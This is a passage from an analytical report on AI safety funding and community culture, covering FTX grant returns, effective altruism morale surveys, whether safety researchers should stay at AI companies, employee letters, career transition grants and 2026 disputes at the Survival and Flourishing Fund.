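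The Navigation Fund, the foundation of technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, promised $20 million a year, more than Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave together in 2025. The promise no longer appears on the foundation's website. A grantee that had planned around the money would have lost it, even though there was no bankruptcy, scandal or announcement.

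## Community norms and the decision to stay or leave

On 13 November 2022, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the company had very likely committed an outrageous fraud and that he was furious with its leaders. He had already said that raising huge sums for good causes could not justify fraud. Such statements probably made it easier for people with effective altruist funding to carry on without seeming to defend Sam Bankman-Fried. But returning a bankrupt donor's money can be a much greater sacrifice than condemning him.

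### Disclosing and returning FTX money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside until it knew whom to pay. In 2024 it returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

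ARC called returning its FTX grant a particularly straightforward decision, because it hadn't spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

Some recipients disclosed much smaller sums. Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), published eight days after the bankruptcy filing, concerns a $30,000 grant towards a research retreat. Organisations outside the field behaved similarly. ProPublica (2023) announced that it had agreed to return its Bankman-Fried money voluntarily, as it had promised the year before. Returning the money was ordinary good conduct for a nonprofit that could afford it.

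A statement like ARC's was a legal risk for a poorer grantee. Suppose a researcher received $80,000, spent $60,000 on rent and taxes, and then wrote that all $80,000 morally belonged to FTX's victims. The estate's lawyers might have settled for the remaining $20,000, but after that statement they could quote the researcher's own words in court. Some of the money might also have gone to an investment firm that had bought customers' claims cheaply. Someone from outside effective altruism called it hypocritical for grantees to discuss whether anyone could legally force them to repay. That criticism is fair to grantees who still had the money, but much less fair to those who had spent it while doing the work they were hired to do.

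### Morale in effective altruism after FTX

The most useful evidence on morale is Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, which reports responses from 1,312 people in December 2022. They rated their satisfaction with the effective altruism community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. The crisis had given 58% of them concerns about the movement's central organisations, they said, but only 25% had concerns about its principles. Nearly a third had substantially lost trust in its public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with the movement publicly.

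Morale doesn't seem to have recovered in the following year. Average satisfaction was 7.26 in the 2020 survey, 6.99 shortly after the collapse, and 6.77 in a follow-up of 398 people around the end of 2023. In the follow-up, 39% said they were less engaged than a year earlier and 29% said more engaged. About 31% had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still promoting its ideas or projects, but only 4% had stopped working on such projects altogether.

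In an assessment of its own strategy, the Centre for Effective Altruism reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025. The growth could have come entirely from new members rather than from people returning.

Surveys like these tend to miss the people who were hurt most. Suppose a community of 1,000 people has an average satisfaction of 7.5. A scandal lowers everyone's score by half a point, and the 100 least satisfied members, who now average 3.5, leave. The remaining 900 average about 7.4, so a survey would show almost no change. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this possibility but points out that angry people may be more willing to answer.

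The results are only limited evidence about AI safety researchers. Respondents who prioritised longtermist causes more, including AI risk, had fewer concerns after FTX and more trust in the main organisations. But the most engaged respondents, who probably include many full-time researchers, had more concerns about those organisations and their leaders. In the 2024 survey, respondents' intention to stay in effective altruism barely varied with how much they prioritised AI risk. Someone can also leave the movement and keep the same research job, and many AI safety researchers never belonged to it.

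### Whether to stay at a company one distrusts

A safety researcher who distrusts an AI company's leaders faces a harder choice than someone who has merely lost patience with a movement. The best argument for staying is that some work can be done only inside the company. An outsider could hardly have done Tomek Korbak's work on monitoring the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models. Concerns from OpenAI's researchers also reportedly led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If researchers with those concerns had already resigned, fewer people would have been left to raise them.

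The value of staying depends on who would take the job otherwise. Suppose a researcher expects four serious disputes over releases in the next two years and has a 10% chance of changing the company's decision in each. The chance of succeeding at least once is about 34%. A less determined replacement might have a 7% chance each time, or about 25% overall. Staying therefore adds about nine percentage points rather than 34, though that may still be worth more than anything the researcher could do elsewhere.

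The best argument for leaving is that a safety researcher can do harm by staying. The company can point to respected staff when critics question its intentions, even if executives ignore those staff. Researchers may also get used to defeats that would have shocked them when they joined, particularly if they would lose valuable shares by resigning. Researchers who leave can publish more freely, advise legislators, or take their research to an employer that will support it, as Jan Leike did when he joined Anthropic.

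New arrangements with outside evaluators slightly weaken the argument for staying. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for METR, for example, may keep some of the access that used to require a job at the company, but could no longer take part in everyday decisions about how to train a model.

When Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he told his colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. That was good advice for employees whose managers were willing to listen. Since the disputed firings of October 2026, an employee would be sensible to check exactly what the company's rules on sensitive information allow before acting on that advice.

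Researchers can protect themselves from slowly lowering their standards by writing down in advance what would make them leave. For example, they might decide to resign if executives twice overrule a recommended delay without giving a reason, or if the safety team loses half its computing power. The conditions needn't be binding, but they make it harder to explain away each disappointment. A researcher who can't name any decision they hope to influence in the next year has a weak case for staying.

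### Letters from employees

Employees have more power when they act together, though they aren't necessarily right. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for Sam Altman's reinstatement, and he was back within days. OpenAI could hardly have operated without them. At least one signatory later changed their mind as more information came out. The number of signatures was a good indication of what the staff would do, but it was weak evidence about whether the board had been right to dismiss him.

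The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had only 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at DeepMind, was still doing interpretability research there at the end of 2025.

The letter asked companies not to use contracts to block criticism about risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

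OpenAI had promised to change its exit agreements before the letter appeared, so that change can't be credited to the letter. A California law passed in 2025 comes closer to what the signatories wanted. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The letter may have helped the case for these rules, but legislators had other reasons to act. The law is also much less useful to someone who discusses a risk with an outside researcher, which was one of the issues in dispute when OpenAI fired Korbak and his colleagues.

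A second employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same month, which makes the letter's effect very hard to isolate. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training later that year, but cited security and alignment as their reasons. Without records of what executives discussed, there is no good basis for crediting the letter with either pause.

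### Paid routes back into the field

People who resign on principle, or whose employer loses its funding, need an income while they look for other safety work. BlueDot Impact's career transition grants generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, according to Manifund, and the application takes about 45 minutes. A separate programme offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people starting a new project or organisation, and applicants get a decision in about four weeks.

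Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, gives transition grants of up to $500,000 and reports having supported 200 career transitions. The German investor Jan Beckers's foundation has funded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps people who speak out.

These programmes would be more convincing if they reported how many recipients were still doing safety work two years later. BlueDot's 95 transition grants have averaged about $59,000. If half the recipients would have made the move without a grant, BlueDot spent about $118,000 per additional person. If a third of those additional people leave within two years, the cost rises to about $177,000 for each one who stays. That might still be good value for an experienced researcher who would otherwise leave the field, but it is expensive for someone who only wants to try safety work.

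### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 disputes

Grantmakers rarely criticise their own foundations in public, but one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders did so in *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post published before the fund had announced that year's grants. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the author found it took far more. One task was to score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The author thought they had read none of the applications in full.

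The author also worried that some recommenders didn't understand how their choices affected grants. Recommenders draw a curve showing the value of giving an applicant more money, rather than naming an amount, and software turns the curves into recommendations. One experienced recommender initially assigned no value to funding above $1.7 million for any applicant, then raised the limit for some applicants after the author objected. A recommender who thought they might be the person described said the limit had made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the post.

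A member of the organising team replied with corrections. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and applicants who couldn't wait had received more than $8 million in faster grants that April and May. The team had found four damaged notes in its records and offered to help restore them. It also admitted its software wasn't consistently good enough. The exchange was fairly healthy, since readers could compare the complaint with the reply and see that both sides had a point.

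Other responses were less encouraging. One commenter suggested that a private note might have been better, because the post would hurt the fund's reputation. The recommender who had endorsed the post said the fund had suggested waiting until September, when it would have a final policy, to write about the issue that concerned them most. The fund was also due to decide its grants in September, so criticism published then could easily come too late to help that year's applicants.

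Part of the confusion concerned the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel of outside advisers, which the fund had wrongly described as having a veto. In the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), chief executive Ethan Ashkie takes responsibility for the mistake. The fund typically tells recommenders how many advisory organisations supported or opposed a grant, but keeps each organisation's opinion confidential. This lets advisers criticise a powerful organisation in their field without fear of retaliation, but applicants cannot find out whether an objection came from a competitor.

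In October the fund withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Manifund quotes the fund as saying he had made public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund has a general policy against working with people who spread messages advocating violence, though Manifund's account does not connect that policy to Wentworth's case.

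Donors are entitled to refuse to fund someone whose statements they find disturbing, and doing so openly was better than quietly dropping the grant. But "objectionable" is a vague standard. Other grantees can't tell whether they would lose funding for endorsing violence, insulting a donor or holding an unpopular opinion, and cautious ones may avoid all three. A published rule and a chance to reply before the decision would make it easier for grantees to speak freely about anything the rule doesn't prohibit.

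### Loyalty and evidence in a close community

Some harsh critics have kept their influence in the field. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, a 2021 account of his time as a recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that specific things in effective altruism were deeply wrong, and that this was compatible with the movement being unusually good. Five years later he is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which has some of the same donors. But he is a well-known writer, and the best-known critics are mostly people who could safely speak out, so his experience is little comfort to a junior researcher whose rent depends on one grant.

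Close communities can also treat trust in a person as if it were evidence. Many organisations close to effective altruism accepted FTX's money, although Our World in Data had turned it down. FTX had funded the longtermist part of the movement most heavily, yet longtermists were the less worried group in the Rethink Priorities survey. They may have known the organisations better and had good grounds for trusting them, or they may have been defending their friends. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

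Many of the field's grantmakers have also made grants only within effective altruism, so they have had little chance to see how other foundations check applicants or handle complaints. Young (2026), another Lightcone Commons evaluator, worries in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field may be returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022. Young would like somebody to set up a way to report problems in AI safety, but doesn't know how to do it without making people afraid to speak.

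Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied that there should be an "AI safety court" to judge allegations for the field's events and organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a community health team, but he doesn't think it tries to do this, and its work focuses more on effective altruism than on AI safety. A court could give accused people a proper hearing and spare organisations from relying on rumours. It would also need money, most likely from a donor whose grantees it would have to judge.
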